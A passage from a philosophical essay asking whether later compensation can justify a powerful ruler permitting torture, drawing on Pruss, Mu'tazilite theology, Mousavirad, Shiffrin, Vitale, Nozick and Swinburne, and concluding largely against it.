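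Some Christians think the value of repair is so great that it explains why God allowed there to be something to repair. Adams, in *Plantinga on "Felix Culpa"*, discusses Alvin Plantinga's suggestion that God made a world like ours because he wanted it to include two very great goods, his becoming human in Jesus and his atoning for human sin. These goods are fitting only in a world with enough sin and suffering. Adams objects that this turns people, with their sin and suffering, into means to God's cosmic aims. Even someone who accepts Plantinga's suggestion would find it hard to apply to the ruler. However skilfully a machine healed the captive, we would not think the world better because the captive had needed healing. We admire the courage of firefighters, and Pruss even suggests that it could be a greater good than the absence of fires, but a city that let a house burn so that its firefighters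 could be brave would have misunderstood their purpose, which is to protect people from fires.

In a comment under the post, Pruss more simply defines an evil as gratuitous if God would have a decisive moral reason not to allow it. This makes it trivially true that a perfect God permits no gratuitous evil, so the definition can't prove much, but it directs attention to the agent's reasons. The three days of torture give the ruler a strong reason to stop the man, and the gift gives it no reason to hold back, since it can give the gift either way. Pruss's best-known defence of compensation, about an archer with a medal to win, depends on the archer having a reason not to help apart from the compensation, which the ruler lacks.

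## Whether repair can complete another reason for not preventing

Suppose the ruler had a reason for allowing the torture, but it was too weak to justify doing so. The gift can't justify it either, because the ruler could give the gift without allowing the torture. A defender could still argue that the reason and the gift are enough together, since the reason explains why the ruler didn't intervene and the gift ensures that the captive isn't worse off overall. This claim is more modest than the original and harder to dismiss.

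### Unjust pain and pointless pain

Muslim theologians were debating the modest claim a thousand years ago. The Mu'tazilites held that human reason can tell good from evil and that God never does evil, so they had to explain why he sends illness and disability to people who have done nothing to deserve them. They answered that he owes these people *'iwad*, or compensation. Their rivals, the Ash'arites, thought God owes nobody anything.

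The Mu'tazilites disagreed about whether compensation was enough to justify God's causing pain. By the usual account, Abu Ali al-Jubba'i, who led the Basra school around the year 900, thought that God may cause pain solely to compensate for it. His son Abu Hashim thought that the pain must also serve a purpose. Abd al-Jabbar, who died in about 1025 and wrote at length about suffering, agreed with Abu Hashim. Heemskerk (2000), in *Suffering in Mu'tazilite Theology*, places him in the Bahshamiyya, the branch of the school that descended from Abu Hashim. His exact views can be hard to establish. Gimaret (2001), in *Heemskerk Margaretha T., Suffering in the Mu'tazilite theology*, a review of Heemskerk's book, warns that two treatises based on his works are paraphrases by followers who sometimes depart from him.

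The argument for requiring both compensation and a further purpose is that causing pain can be wrong in two ways. Maraz (2018) explains in *Mu'tezile Kelâmında Bir Hak Ediş Olarak İvazın İlahî ve İnsanî Yönü* that making someone suffer without compensation is unjust, while making her suffer only so that she can be compensated is pointless (*'abath*). A landowner who pays a labourer generously to dig a hole and fill it in doesn't cheat him but does waste his day. The purpose need not benefit the sufferer, since one person's illness might make other people more compassionate or less willing to cause pain.

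A creed by al-Hilli, a later Shi'ite theologian close to the Mu'tazilites, develops these conditions, and *Section 4* prints the relevant part with a commentary. In his account, compensation for pain that God causes must last and must exceed the pain by enough to satisfy any rational being, though it need not come in this life. The pain must also contain a "kindness", which in this theology means something that helps people obey God without forcing them.

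It may seem odd to ask for a kindness when the sufferer already comes out well ahead. The commentary distinguishes three kinds of benefit, and the distinction suggests why compensation alone would not do:

- Grace is a benefit that nobody has earned.
- Compensation is a benefit that God owes, but it brings no honour with it.
- Reward is a benefit that God owes and that comes with honour.

God has to give people difficult duties before he rewards them, because it would be wrong to honour people who have done nothing to deserve it. Iqra Online's *Allamah al-Hilli on Reward, Punishment and Intercession in his Kashf Al-Murad* quotes the theologian Tusi, who adds that the duties would be futile if God gave rewards from the start. Compensation includes no honour, so except that God owes it, it is a benefit he could have given as grace. Pain that leads only to compensation therefore achieves little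 that God could not have achieved without it.

The ruler's gift is compensation in this sense because the captive receives it for what she suffered, not for anything she did. By Abu Hashim's standard, letting her suffer so that she could receive the gift would be pointless even if it were fair.

The theologians had a different rule for pain that people cause. According to Maraz, they thought God would take the compensation from the wrongdoer, by transferring the credit for his good deeds to the victim. Abd al-Jabbar compared God to a guardian whose ward has damaged someone's property, and who pays for the damage out of the ward's own money. This compensation need only equal the harm. In the captive's case, the man would owe her 80, enough to bring her back to zero, and the ruler would only collect the debt.

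The ruler might then claim that it needs no purpose, since the torture is the man's doing. The Mu'tazilites could say something like this about God because they thought he had good reason to leave people able to do wrong. In their view, a duty means nothing to someone whom God compels to fulfil it. But that is a further reason for not intervening, and the ruler has no such reason.

### Mousavirad's two versions

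In modern philosophy of religion, Mousavirad's *Theory of Compensation and the Problem of Evil* (2022) rejects what it calls the weak version of the theory, on which God may permit or even cause any evil that he later compensates. Mousavirad compares such a God to a father who punishes his son for no reason and then makes it up to him. The philosopher Grace Jantzen had similarly objected that compensation can't give her the right to beat her dog whenever she likes and then serve him his favourite liver chowder.

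Mousavirad defends a strong version, which he derives from Muslim theologians. An evil must be necessary for some good, so that it is not futile, and God must compensate the sufferer, so that it is not unjust. If an evil meets both conditions, Mousavirad thinks two common requirements no longer apply:

1. The good need not be greater than the evil.
2. The good need not go to the person who suffers.

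God might therefore create a disabled infant to test the parents' faith, provided he compensates the infant. Human freedom might justify horrors even if, as William Rowe argued, it is not valuable enough to outweigh them.

In *Assessing a Revised Compensation Theodicy*, Bruce Reichenbach tests the strong version by extending the case of the kidnapper who promises to pay his victim. In one variation, the kidnapper also says that the torture is a chance to develop courage, which makes him seem more sadistic and no less guilty. In another, he posts pictures of the torture online so that outraged strangers will strengthen their own characters. Reichenbach thinks this is worse still, because it uses the victim merely as a means to other people's improvement. He makes the same complaint about the case of the disabled infant, and adds that raising any child would give the parents plenty of opportunities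 to grow.

He also points out that Mousavirad has to show that every evil produces some good, but his examples show only that some goods require evil. Freedom doesn't require evil, since people can be free to do wrong without ever doing it.

These objections seem right about causing evils for the sake of their good effects, which Mousavirad says God may do. They don't settle how to judge someone who permits a harm because preventing it would mean giving up too much, and who gains nothing from the harm itself.

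Mousavirad's own figures reveal another problem. He compares a world where 60 percent evil, including horrors, leads to 40 percent good with a milder world where 30 percent evil leads to 20 percent good. He thinks God should prefer the world with horrors, because it contains more good and God will compensate for all its harms. Reichenbach objects that by this reasoning there should have been more genocides. The error is easier to see if we treat the percentages as amounts.

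| World | Good minus evil | If God compensates exactly the evil in each world | If God gives 60 in every world |
|---|---|---|---|
| With horrors | −20 | +40 | +40 |
| Milder | −10 | +20 | +50 |
| With neither the evil nor the good | 0 | 0 | +60 |

The world with horrors ranks first only if God gives less to people who have suffered less. If he is equally generous in every world, it ranks last, just as it would if he gave nobody anything. The compensation makes horrors seem worthwhile because people in the milder worlds don't receive it.

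### The archer and the dog

In a 2014 post, Pruss offers a better case for the modest claim. An Olympic archer is about to take the last shot of her career, which will decide whether she wins a gold medal. In the stands, a vicious dog is attacking a spectator who is terrified of dogs. She could kill the dog painlessly, and nobody else can stop it, but she would lose the medal. The medal alone is not worth the spectator's suffering, so if nothing else were relevant, she would have a duty to shoot the dog. However, she is rich, and she knows that he will recover completely and that a large cheque would leave him much better off, both in fact and in his own opinion. She shoots at the target, wins and pays him.

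Pruss thinks she is justified. Pruss is terrified of dogs too, and would accept a bite to have the rest of the mortgage paid off, but not half of it.

Several conditions make the case persuasive:

1. The archer would lose something important by preventing the bite.
2. The bite is neither her goal nor a means to it, since she would win just the same if the dog ran away.
3. The bite does no permanent damage.
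4. She is certain to pay, and the payment is certain to be enough by the spectator's own standards.
5. She is not responsible for the dog's being there. Pruss is less sure of the verdict if she is, and if she foresaw the attack.

Pruss's view and Mousavirad's differ over whether it matters how important the thing she would lose is. Suppose the archer has finished competing and is eating a sandwich, which will get cold if she puts it down to shoot the dog. She finishes the sandwich and pays the spectator the same amount. Eating a hot sandwich is a good, and she could not have had it while saving him, so the strong version of Mousavirad's theory seems to justify her. Hardly anyone would agree, although the spectator ends up as well off as in Pruss's story. Even if repair can complete a serious reason for not preventing harm, it doesn't make a trivial reason sufficient.

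### Whether he would have had the money anyway

Suppose the bite is worth −50 to the spectator and the cheque +70. The medal is worth +20 to the archer, who is so rich that writing the cheque is worth only −5 to her.

| What the archer does | Spectator | Archer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots the dog and pays nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoots at the target and pays nothing | −50 | +20 | −30 |
| Shoots at the target and pays | +20 | +15 | +35 |
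| Shoots the dog and pays | +70 | −5 | +65 |

The last option is best for the spectator, just as stopping the man and giving the gift was best for the captive. But the ruler could do both without giving up anything more, while the archer would have to give up the medal. The archer also has no duty to pay off a stranger's mortgage. The most the spectator could demand was that she shoot the dog, which would have left him at zero, and he prefers +20.

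Suppose the spectator is her brother, and she has already decided to give him the money for his birthday. If she shoots the dog, he ends up at +70, and if she lets it bite him, he ends up at +20. Letting it bite him therefore leaves him 50 worse off and gains her the medal, which Pruss stipulates isn't worth that harm. The cheque is the same size as before, but she can no longer use it to justify her decision. The same is true if she borrowed the money from him last year and is only paying it back.

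If *c* is what he receives when the dog bites him and *g* is what he would have received otherwise, her decision changes his position by:

−50 + (*c* − *g*)

With *c* at 70, he gains 20 if *g* is zero, breaks even if *g* is 20 and loses 50 if *g* is 70. Only the extra money counts as repair. The archer may owe him compensation once the dog has bitten him, but this makes no difference, because he would not have had that money without the bite.

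A variant that Pruss also accepts does badly on this test. A very rich archer knows that dogs sometimes bite people in one part of the stadium, so before the competition she sends everyone there a cheque large enough to compensate for a bite. When she shoots, she doesn't need to think about dogs. But by then the spectators have the money whether or not a dog bites them, so one who is bitten is 50 worse off. She could say that she would have sent no cheques if she had meant to keep watch. That may make the arrangement good for the spectators, but it gives her no new reason to ignore the dog in front of her. If they took the money in exchange for running the risk, she might have such a reason, but it would come from their agreement rather than the payment itself. Pruss has a separate doubt about compensating human beings in advance, because we see our lives as stories, and a terrible ending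 matters a great deal however good the earlier parts were.

Under this test, the more good a ruler would give the captive anyway, the less its gifts can help to justify permitting her torture. If a benevolent ruler would give her decades of good life whether or not she was tortured, then *g* equals *c*, and the gift can't help to justify anything. A less generous ruler that gave such gifts only as compensation could at least say that she would not have had those decades without the torture.

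Perhaps the ruler can't give everyone such a gift and reserves it for those who have suffered most. Then the captive would have gone without it if the ruler had stopped the man, but the ruler could have given it to somebody else, who might have enjoyed it just as much. For a ruler who cares equally about everyone, the +200 appears on both sides of the comparison, and the torture is still a loss of 80. The archer can escape this argument because she may care more about her own money and career than about a stranger's mortgage, but an impartial ruler can't say that it would have kept the gift for itself.

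Repair can still make an impartial ruler's decision fair. For example, suppose a hundred households depend on a reservoir during a dry summer. Heavy rain upstream is about to flood a farmer's field, and the ruler could save the field only by opening a gate that would empty the reservoir. Each household gains 1 unit of benefit if the water is kept, and the farmer loses 50 if the field floods. The ruler has good reason to leave the gate shut, since the net benefit is 50, but it seems unfair for the farmer to bear the whole loss. If each household gives the farmer half of its gain, the farmer loses nothing overall and every household still benefits.

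This supports Mousavirad's claim that the good may go to someone other than the sufferer, but not his claim that the good may be smaller than the evil. If keeping the water were worth only 20 in all, the households could not compensate the farmer out of their gains, and a ruler that paid the farmer from its own funds would be spending 50 that could have done as much good elsewhere. Repair can make up for the archer's reason being too small, but an impartial ruler can use it only to spread the loss from a decision that was worth making anyway.

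### The blink of an eye

In *Musings on authority*, Pruss (2017) argues that people have more authority to impose hardships on themselves than on others. Someone with no dependants might accept a 40 percent risk of death in order to write a masterpiece, but could not impose that risk on a student for the same reason. Pruss suspects that God has even more authority over us than we have over ourselves, but does not claim to have shown why. Such authority, like the rights Swinburne claims God has as our benefactor, would not extend to the ruler.

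A few days earlier, in a post called *The blink of an eye response to the problem of evil*, Pruss had turned the lesson of the archer into a general principle. Typically, we have no duty to prevent someone's suffering when two conditions hold:

- Preventing it would destroy an important good.
- We will compensate the sufferer by much more than she suffers.

Pruss adds that it would be wrong to inflict serious, undeserved harm on purpose, even with a plan to compensate. This makes the principle narrower than the Mu'tazilites' theory, under which God may cause the pain.

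Pruss thinks that the usual theodicies name goods that do depend on God's permitting evil, such as freedom, the growth of character and orderly laws of nature. People worry that these goods don't justify so much suffering. Pruss replies that a century of suffering is very short compared with an endless life, that someone who has built a good character will have it forever, and that God has unlimited time to compensate her. He had earlier applied the same idea to Rowe's example of a fawn that burns slowly to death in a forest fire. God might want the laws of nature to have as few exceptions as possible. That reason alone seems too weak to justify leaving the fawn in agony for days, but it may be enough if God also compensates the fawn in an afterlife.

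Beaty uses the principle against James Sterba, who argues that a good God would step in to stop horrors, as a superhero would. Beaty accepts that freedom alone does not explain why God permits them, so he needs compensation to complete the explanation. He also answers the worry that God would compensate people only if he had wronged them, noting that a generous employer may give an injured worker paid leave even though the accident was nobody's fault. That is true, but the employer could not have prevented the accident. If he had seen the guard come off the machine and left the machine running, the worker would want to know why, and he would not have explained it by giving her paid leave.

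Beaty argues only that God and horrors could exist together, so it is enough for him that God might have a good reason for permitting them. Someone who wants to show that permitting a particular horror was right has to say what preventing it would have destroyed. One more exception to the laws of nature, or one less opportunity for a torturer to use his freedom, seems a much smaller loss than nature's whole order or human freedom in general, whereas the archer would lose her entire medal by shooting one dog.

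Endless life may also fail the test of giving victims more than they would have had anyway. Pruss thinks that God, if he exists, very probably gives it to everyone who doesn't deserve annihilation, so victims would need something extra. The commentary in *Section 4* reports a disagreement about this. The Ash'arites thought paradise was enough recompense for pain, while the Shi'ites thought God owed sufferers something more. On the Shi'ite view, he owes it even to sinners who have suffered, and compensates them by cancelling part of their punishment, although he spreads the relief so thinly that they don't notice it.

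Reichenbach objects in *Assessing a Revised Compensation Theodicy* that unequal happiness would fill paradise with jealousy. This objection seems weak, since we don't usually envy accident victims their damages, and people in paradise are presumably less envious than we are. His question about whether justice requires the fawn to know that God is compensating it is better. If justice does require this, the sinners' unnoticed relief would not be enough either.

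A God of unlimited means could give the extra happiness to everyone, so he seems to be in the same position as the generous ruler. Pruss could reply that God can always give more, so he has to stop somewhere, and nobody can complain merely because he didn't go further. But this doesn't explain why he should stop at a higher point for torture victims. The natural explanation is that this is only fair to them, which makes sense if he already had a good enough reason to let the torture happen.

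### From a bite to three days of torture

The captive's case differs from the archer's in two ways: torture is far worse than a bite, and the ruler would lose nothing by preventing it. We can vary these two factors separately.

In the first variation, the archer has finished competing, so she would not lose a medal by shooting the dog. She watches it bite the spectator and then writes him the cheque. She is no better than the rich lifeguard who let the swimmer struggle and then paid off his mortgage. Pruss's principle does not excuse her, because shooting the dog would have destroyed nothing of any importance, so she had no reason against shooting that the cheque could complete.

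Suppose the medal is at stake again, but the harm is worse. Beyond the target, the archer sees a man forcing a woman into a van. She knows that he will torture the woman for three days, and that only an arrow through a tyre can stop him. If she shoots at the target instead, she will win the medal and can later give the woman a fortune. The torture is worth −80 and the fortune +200, so the woman ends up at +120, much better than the spectator's +20. Almost everyone would think the archer had done something terrible by shooting at the target, even though she would have a stronger defence than before if only the arithmetic mattered.

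Part of the explanation is that the conditions no longer hold. Torture usually does lasting damage, and the archer can't be sure that money will make up for it. The woman's valuation may also change so much that there is no single answer to whether the payment is enough. Pruss can say what a dog bite would be worth in mortgage payments, but a person who has to put a price on being tortured may have no idea, or may refuse to name one.

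But suppose the archer could be certain that the woman would recover completely and receive a payment she would think more than sufficient. Letting the torture happen for the sake of a medal still seems wrong. However good the repair is, the further reason seems to have to be in proportion to the harm. If shooting the tyre would send the van into a crowd and kill five people, the archer would be right not to shoot, with or without a payment. A medal is far too weak a reason for repair to make the difference, but repair may do so in some cases between these two. If the archer could save the woman only by losing a hand, it is unclear whether she would have to do it, and the archer's readiness to spend her fortune on the woman's recovery might count in her favour.

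Making both changes at once gives the captive's case.

| Condition | Archer and dog | Archer and torturer | Ruler and captive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention would destroy an important good | Yes | Yes, but too small for the harm | No |
| The harm is not a means | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| There is no lasting damage | Yes | Very unlikely | Only if every repair works |
| The payment is certain and enough | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful |
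| The victim would not have received it anyway | Yes | Yes | No, if the ruler would have given it regardless |

The ruler had no part in the captive's capture, so it meets Pruss's condition about responsibility. It is harder to say whether the ruler uses the torture as a means. The archer is clearly aiming at a medal and would be glad if the dog ran off, but the ruler has no separate goal of this kind. If it lets the torture happen so that it will have something to compensate, the torture is a means to the compensation, and the ruler would be disappointed if the captive escaped. If it isn't aiming at anything, the torture is not a means, but then the ruler is letting the captive suffer for no purpose, which is what Abu Hashim's followers called pointless.

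## Whether someone may be made better off by way of a horror

The ruler's biggest problem so far has been that it could give the captive everything it promises without letting anyone torture her. Suppose it can't, because the better decades depend on a change that the three days make in her brain, and nobody knows a gentler way to produce it. If the ruler stops the man, she stays at zero. If it lets him carry on, she ends up at +120. Nothing in the research on trauma suggests that this could happen, but it is the strongest case for the ruler. I will call this version "the locked gift".

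If all that mattered were how well off she ends up, the ruler ought to stand by and even keep the neighbour from breaking down the door. Few people would accept that. The natural explanation is that she has a right not to be tortured, which others may not override just because she would benefit. But we do sometimes hurt people for their own good without asking them, so we also need to explain when that is allowed.

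### Gold from the sky

A rescuer finds an unconscious man in a wreck that is about to burn, and can get him out only by breaking his arm. Obviously he should break it. Suppose instead that a doctor could put an unconscious patient through a painful procedure to make her a faster runner. Vitale (2020), in *Non-Identity Theodicy*, thinks this would generally be suspect, even if the speed benefited her more than the pain harmed her. In both cases, nobody can ask the patient, who would be better off overall.

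Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, explains the difference by the purpose of the injury. Breaking the arm prevents a greater harm, while the procedure gives a pure benefit, which makes someone better off without saving her from anything worse. Shiffrin thinks we may often inflict a lesser harm on someone who can't consent to prevent a greater one, but not to give her a pure benefit.

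In Shiffrin's main example, a rich man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of the next island, who are already comfortable. He can't visit them or send a message because of old tensions between the two governments, so he makes a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, and drops them from a plane near passers-by. He tries not to hit anyone but knows that he might. Most people are delighted, but one cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. Unlucky admits that he is better off on the whole, but isn't sure that he would have agreed to the risk beforehand. Shiffrin thinks that Wealthy owes him an apology and should answer for the injury, even though the gold benefits Unlucky far more than the injury harms him. If the islanders had been starving and needed the gold to buy food, we would judge Wealthy much more kindly.

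Someone could think that Wealthy behaved badly because a lump of gold falling from a plane might have killed somebody. If the gold had instead been certain to break one arm and do nothing worse, opinions would divide. Plenty of people would accept a broken arm for $5 million, and some would say that Wealthy did Unlucky a favour. The apology doesn't settle whether Wealthy acted wrongly, because we also apologise for harm that we were right to cause, as a driver might after wrecking someone's fence to avoid hitting a child.

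The rule also has clear exceptions. Vitale's friend Adam cannot speak or use his arms and legs. Moving him to take him swimming causes him some pain, but his smile in the water leaves little doubt that it is worth doing. Another exception is parents making their children wear braces. Vitale suspects that all the exceptions involve at most moderate harm.

A more theoretical objection is that the distinction depends on how we describe things. Every benefit saves someone from going without it, so the gold saved Unlucky from being $5 million poorer than he might have been. If harm is simply being worse off than one might have been, there are no pure benefits. Vitale replies that harm involves being badly off. A baseball star who expects his pay to rise from $15 million to $25 million but gets only $20 million has not been harmed. Our judgments about fairness also seem to fit the distinction.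 Someone with one present and two children might give it to neither, but if both children were in serious danger and she could save only one, nobody would tell her to save neither.

The distinction is less clear for death. Shiffrin includes death in her list of harms. *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (Harman 2004) counts early death, because it measures harm against a healthy state that includes a normal human lifespan. If the ruler's gift were forty extra years after the age of ninety, it would be a pure benefit by Harman's standard, but by Shiffrin's it might save the captive from a harm. This could help a defender of the ruler, since if torture were the only way to keep her from dying at thirty-five, the ruler would be rather like the surgeon of 1840 who had no anaesthetic. But the ruler promised to make her decades better, not to add more of them, so its gift is mostly a pure benefit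 on either view.

### A prisoner who came out ahead

Harman imagines a man whom the Nazis imprison in a concentration camp. He suffers many harms there, but the experience so enriches his character and understanding that his life is better than it would otherwise have been. Harman says such cases are highly unusual, but the argument requires only that they be possible. Imprisoning him was still wrong. So benefits can outweigh harms in two senses. They can be larger than the harms, as this man's were, or they can make it permissible to cause the harms, which his did not.

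Harman imagines that the Nazis foresaw that the prisoner would benefit, and locked him up out of a perverse wish to improve his life. This would still have been wrong, so the Nazis' not knowing or caring that he would benefit cannot be all that made it wrong. Harman doesn't think his lack of consent is the full explanation either, since part of what made it wrong was how awful the camp was to live through.

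Harman admits that benefits do seem to make harm permissible in some cases, as when armies put recruits through brutal boot camps or parents are harsh with their children for their own good. Harman leaves open why the concentration camp is different. The severity of the harm must be part of the answer. Another part may be that boot camps are meant to keep soldiers alive in battle, so the benefit isn't a pure one.

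We can build the asymmetry into the captive's sum in two ways. One is to give harm extra weight, so that the ruler may stand by only if

gift > *k* × 80

where *k* is greater than 1. If *k* is 3, the torture weighs 240, and a gift of 200 is not enough. But a gift of 250 would be, and a rich enough ruler can always offer more. The other way is to set a limit, so that beyond a certain severity no pure benefit is enough, whatever its size. The broken arm fits either version, since someone who objects to Wealthy's $5 million might accept $50 million. Only the limit rules out the torture however much the ruler gives.

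### Vitale's four cases

Vitale argues for a limit. He sorts cases by what the agent does and what the harm is for. An agent *causes* a harm if they know that it will follow from their action and would not happen otherwise, *permits* it if they knowingly fail to prevent it, and *risks* it if they make it more likely without knowing that it will happen. The harm may be for a pure benefit or for avoiding something worse. That gives six combinations, and Vitale describes a family for each of the four that he finds in well-known theodicies.

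| Case | What the parents do | Type | Vitale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They choose surgery that will make their child stronger, cleverer and kinder, after years of some of the worst suffering known | Causing a horror for a pure benefit | Wrong |
| B | Their child catches the same enhancement at school. A pill would stop it, and they don't give him the pill | Permitting a horror for a pure benefit | Wrong |
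| C | They choose an excellent boarding school, with a danger of violent bullying and suicide, over a safe and average one | Risking a horror for a pure benefit | Permissible if the odds are good enough |
| D | A device is about to torture one of their children. A switch would stop it but start another device that tortures the same child or a sibling even more horribly. They leave the switch alone | Permitting a horror to avoid a worse one | Permissible |

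In Case A, nearly everyone who has had the surgery reasonably judges at the end of life that it left them better off. The child would have had a full and worthwhile life without it. Vitale thinks the parents still wronged the child and can't have loved her as parents should.

The parents in Case B might say they did nothing. Vitale accepts that doing nothing may sometimes be easier to excuse, but not when a pill would have spared their child years of agony. His principle is that it is wrong to cause or permit someone to suffer a horror for a pure benefit when you have the right to prevent it and could do so easily, without causing other harm.

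The locked gift is a Case B. The ruler knows what will happen, governs the place and could easily stop the man, and the captive would have gone home to an ordinary life. The original case is worse, because the ruler could have given its gift anyway, whereas Vitale's parents have no other way to give their child the enhancement.

Not everyone will agree that permitting is as bad as this. Suppose you see one of Wealthy's cubes about to land on a stranger. If you shout, he will jump clear and the gold will roll off a cliff into the sea. It's not obvious that you must shout to save him from a bruise that comes with $5 million, and people might disagree about a broken arm. So permitting a harm for the sake of a pure benefit can't always be wrong. But if the cube were going to leave him in agony for three days, surely you should shout. The severity of the harm seems to account for most of our judgment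 about Case B, as we would expect if there is a limit.

Vitale leaves open one possible exception, in which the victim's life would be barely worth living without the horror and there is no less harmful way to give her anything nearly as good. Vitale doubts that even this would be enough to justify permitting a really severe horror, though it is hard to be sure. The captive is nowhere near that situation.

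The ruler's case would be stronger if it fell under D rather than B. Suppose that if anyone interferes, the man's accomplice will seize the captive and torture her for two weeks, and even the ruler can't stop him. Leaving her in the cellar might then be right, but the gift wouldn't help justify it, just as the archer needed no payment to justify sparing the five people in the crowd. Even avoiding something worse may not justify *causing* a horror. Vitale points out that many people condemn the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki while accepting that it prevented greater harm.

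### The road genie

A government that raises a speed limit, largely for convenience, knows that more people will die. This looks like causing horrors for a pure benefit. Vitale answers that the policy only *risks* harm to each particular driver. He then imagines a reliable "road genie" who gives the officials the names and addresses of everyone the new limit will kill horribly. Vitale thinks that raising the limit would then be wrong, because people who only put others at risk can still hope that each of them will be all right.

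That reason seems rather weak, since the officials already knew that some people would not be all right. A better one may be that the limit used to be a good bet for everybody. Suppose a million drivers each gain 1 from quicker journeys, but ten of them die and lose 50,000 each. Before anyone knows the names, each driver has a one in 100,000 chance of dying, an expected loss of 0.5, and so comes out 0.5 ahead. Once the genie has produced the list, the limit is no longer a bet for the ten people on it, because they are certain to die so that others can get home sooner.

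On either explanation, an agent that knows more has fewer excuses, and a superintelligence is much closer to the genie than to the officials. Vitale says something similar about God. Even if God can't know years ahead what people will freely choose, he would see most horrors coming in the minutes before they happen and could stop them then, so he permits horrors rather than merely risking them. The ruler may have taken a risk when it decided how closely to watch the captive's street, but once it knew what the man intended, it was permitting the torture. The chance that the gift will fail doesn't turn this into Case C, because the torture is certain. The ruler also couldn't avoid blame by switching off its cameras, since we blame people for ignorance they have arranged.

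The prospect of repair makes some difference when the horror is only a risk. Vitale thinks parents may often accept a low risk of a horror for the sake of a large pure benefit, but that accepting a high risk is clearly wrong, however likely later goods are to make up for the horror. He thinks accepting a moderate risk is clearly wrong if later goods probably would not make up for the horror, and hard to judge if they very probably would. He also requires those who take the risk to accept liability for any harm that results. A ruler deciding whether to allow mountaineering could therefore reasonably consider how well it can mend people who fall.

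### Why Vitale's own theodicy is no help

Vitale defends God by arguing that none of us would exist without the evils of this world. Small changes in history alter who meets whom and when they conceive, so in a world without wars and plagues, other people would have been born. Vitale suggests that God may have wanted these particular people, and that they can't complain that God should have made a better world with somebody else in it. On this view, the people themselves are the good that justifies God in permitting the evils. That good is neither a pure benefit to them nor a way of saving them from harm.

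This doesn't help the ruler, because the captive is already alive when the man seizes her. She would be the same person if he were stopped. Stopping him might change which children are conceived in the town afterwards, but other children would then be born instead, and the ruler offered the gift to her, not to any children.

### Nozick on paying for violations

A defender might still ask what use a right is to the captive if violating it leaves her richer. In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the political philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) asks more generally why people shouldn't be free to violate one another's rights whenever they compensate the victim in full.

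One of Nozick's answers is about who gets the gains. Suppose a farmer wants to drive his cattle across your land. You would accept £100, and he would pay up to £1,000. If he has to ask first, you will settle on a price in between. If he may cross first and compensate you later, he pays £100 and keeps the whole gain of £900. Nozick thinks this division is unfair and arbitrary. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the ruler, because it makes no profit and the captive gets far more than bare compensation, at least on her later scale.

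Nozick's point about fear is harder to answer. If anyone may assault others as long as he compensates them, people will be afraid, including many who are never assaulted. No particular attacker causes the fear of those who are never assaulted, so no attacker will compensate them for it. Suppose that a million people live under the ruler and that knowing its policy makes each of them worse off by 1. Their total loss is then far greater than the captive's net gain of 120. The ruler could respond by compensating everybody, which a single attacker couldn't do, or by keeping its policy secret. Secrecy would prevent the fear, but people would go on relying on protection they didn't have.

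Nozick observes that we fear some things even when we know we will be fully compensated for them. Yet if three days of torture followed by the gift were really worth +120 to people, they ought to look forward to it, or at least not mind. The fear may be irrational, but it may also mean that, beforehand, people don't regard the gift as making up for the torture.

Nozick also objects that a system of paid violations treats people as means to other people's ends and leaves their plans open to disruption at any moment. In the case of the locked gift, the ruler could reply that it isn't using the captive for anyone else's benefit. But Nozick also rejects force meant for the victim's own good, because each person has her own life to lead. We often accept pain for a later benefit, as at the dentist, but on this view the choice belongs to the person who would feel the pain and receive the benefit,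 and the ruler has made it for her. This seems the hardest of Nozick's answers for the ruler to meet, because neither money nor secrecy removes the objection.

It has a gap, because Nozick's rights mainly limit what people may do to each other, and the man tortured her, not the ruler. A private person who failed to stop him might not have violated her rights. But the ruler governs the place, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that Nozick defends a state whose only job is to protect people's rights. A government that watched the torture without stopping it would have failed at that job.

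Nozick does give compensation a role when there is already a good reason to restrict someone. *The Essential Robert Nozick* (Fraser Institute, 2023) describes his argument that the main protective agency in a territory may forbid people to enforce their own rights privately, because private enforcement endangers everyone else, but must compensate those it restricts. This compensation has the same role as the households' payments to the farmer whose field flooded.

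### The rights of a benefactor

Swinburne takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks that those who have done a great deal for us may make us suffer without our agreement. Parents may send a child to a school she dislikes, and the state may tax its citizens and conscript them to fight a cruel invader. Both have looked after us since before we were old enough to agree to anything. Swinburne sets two limits on this right:

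- The suffering must not outweigh the benefits that the benefactor has given the person and can reasonably be expected to give her.
- The suffering must be the only way to make possible some comparable good, though the good may go to somebody else.

The original captive's case fails the second condition, but the locked gift seems to satisfy both. If Swinburne is right and the ruler is a great enough benefactor, the ruler is permitted to let the man carry on.

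Swinburne's human examples offer less support for this than they seem to, because none combines a horror with a pure benefit. Some involve severe suffering, as when parents in a war zone let a surgeon operate on their baby without anaesthetic, parents allow the transplant between the twins, or conscripts risk being maimed or killed. But these all aim to save a life or protect a population. Other examples aim at something closer to a pure benefit, such as a better education, but the suffering is a few unhappy years at school. Shiffrin's asymmetry would permit most of what Swinburne permits here and still forbid the locked gift.

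Vitale accepts that parents have some special rights of this kind, and asks how far these rights grow as parents do more for their child. They might grow without limit, so that a great enough carer could permissibly cause any evil for the child's overall benefit. Or they might not extend to evils beyond a certain severity, except perhaps in desperate situations. To test the first possibility, Vitale supposes that Helen Keller's life went better because of her childhood illness, and that her parents foresaw this and infected her on purpose. Their foresight and good intentions would not excuse them. Vitale adds that being responsible for a child gives parents a stronger duty to protect her from horrors, so appealing to their role may count against them.

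Swinburne recognises that torture needs a special defence, and says he can understand people who think him callous for attempting one. Part of his answer is that human suffering is limited, since nobody suffers on earth for much more than a hundred years and intense torture usually kills within days, which he calls "God's safety barrier". He also thinks torture gives its victim the chance to settle her character for ever by holding to the good under terrible suffering. This matters because God wants people to be saints but would rather not force sainthood on them. The torturer meanwhile has the opportunity to reject goodness completely. Swinburne concludes that everyone able to make serious moral choices must face some horrendous evil, in this life or afterwards, to enjoy heaven, and he admits that this is a hard conclusion.

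Even someone who finds this plausible of God would struggle to apply it to the ruler. A ruler with superb medicine could keep a victim alive through torture that would otherwise have killed her, which would remove the safety barrier. The pleasant life the ruler gives also has nothing to do with sainthood.

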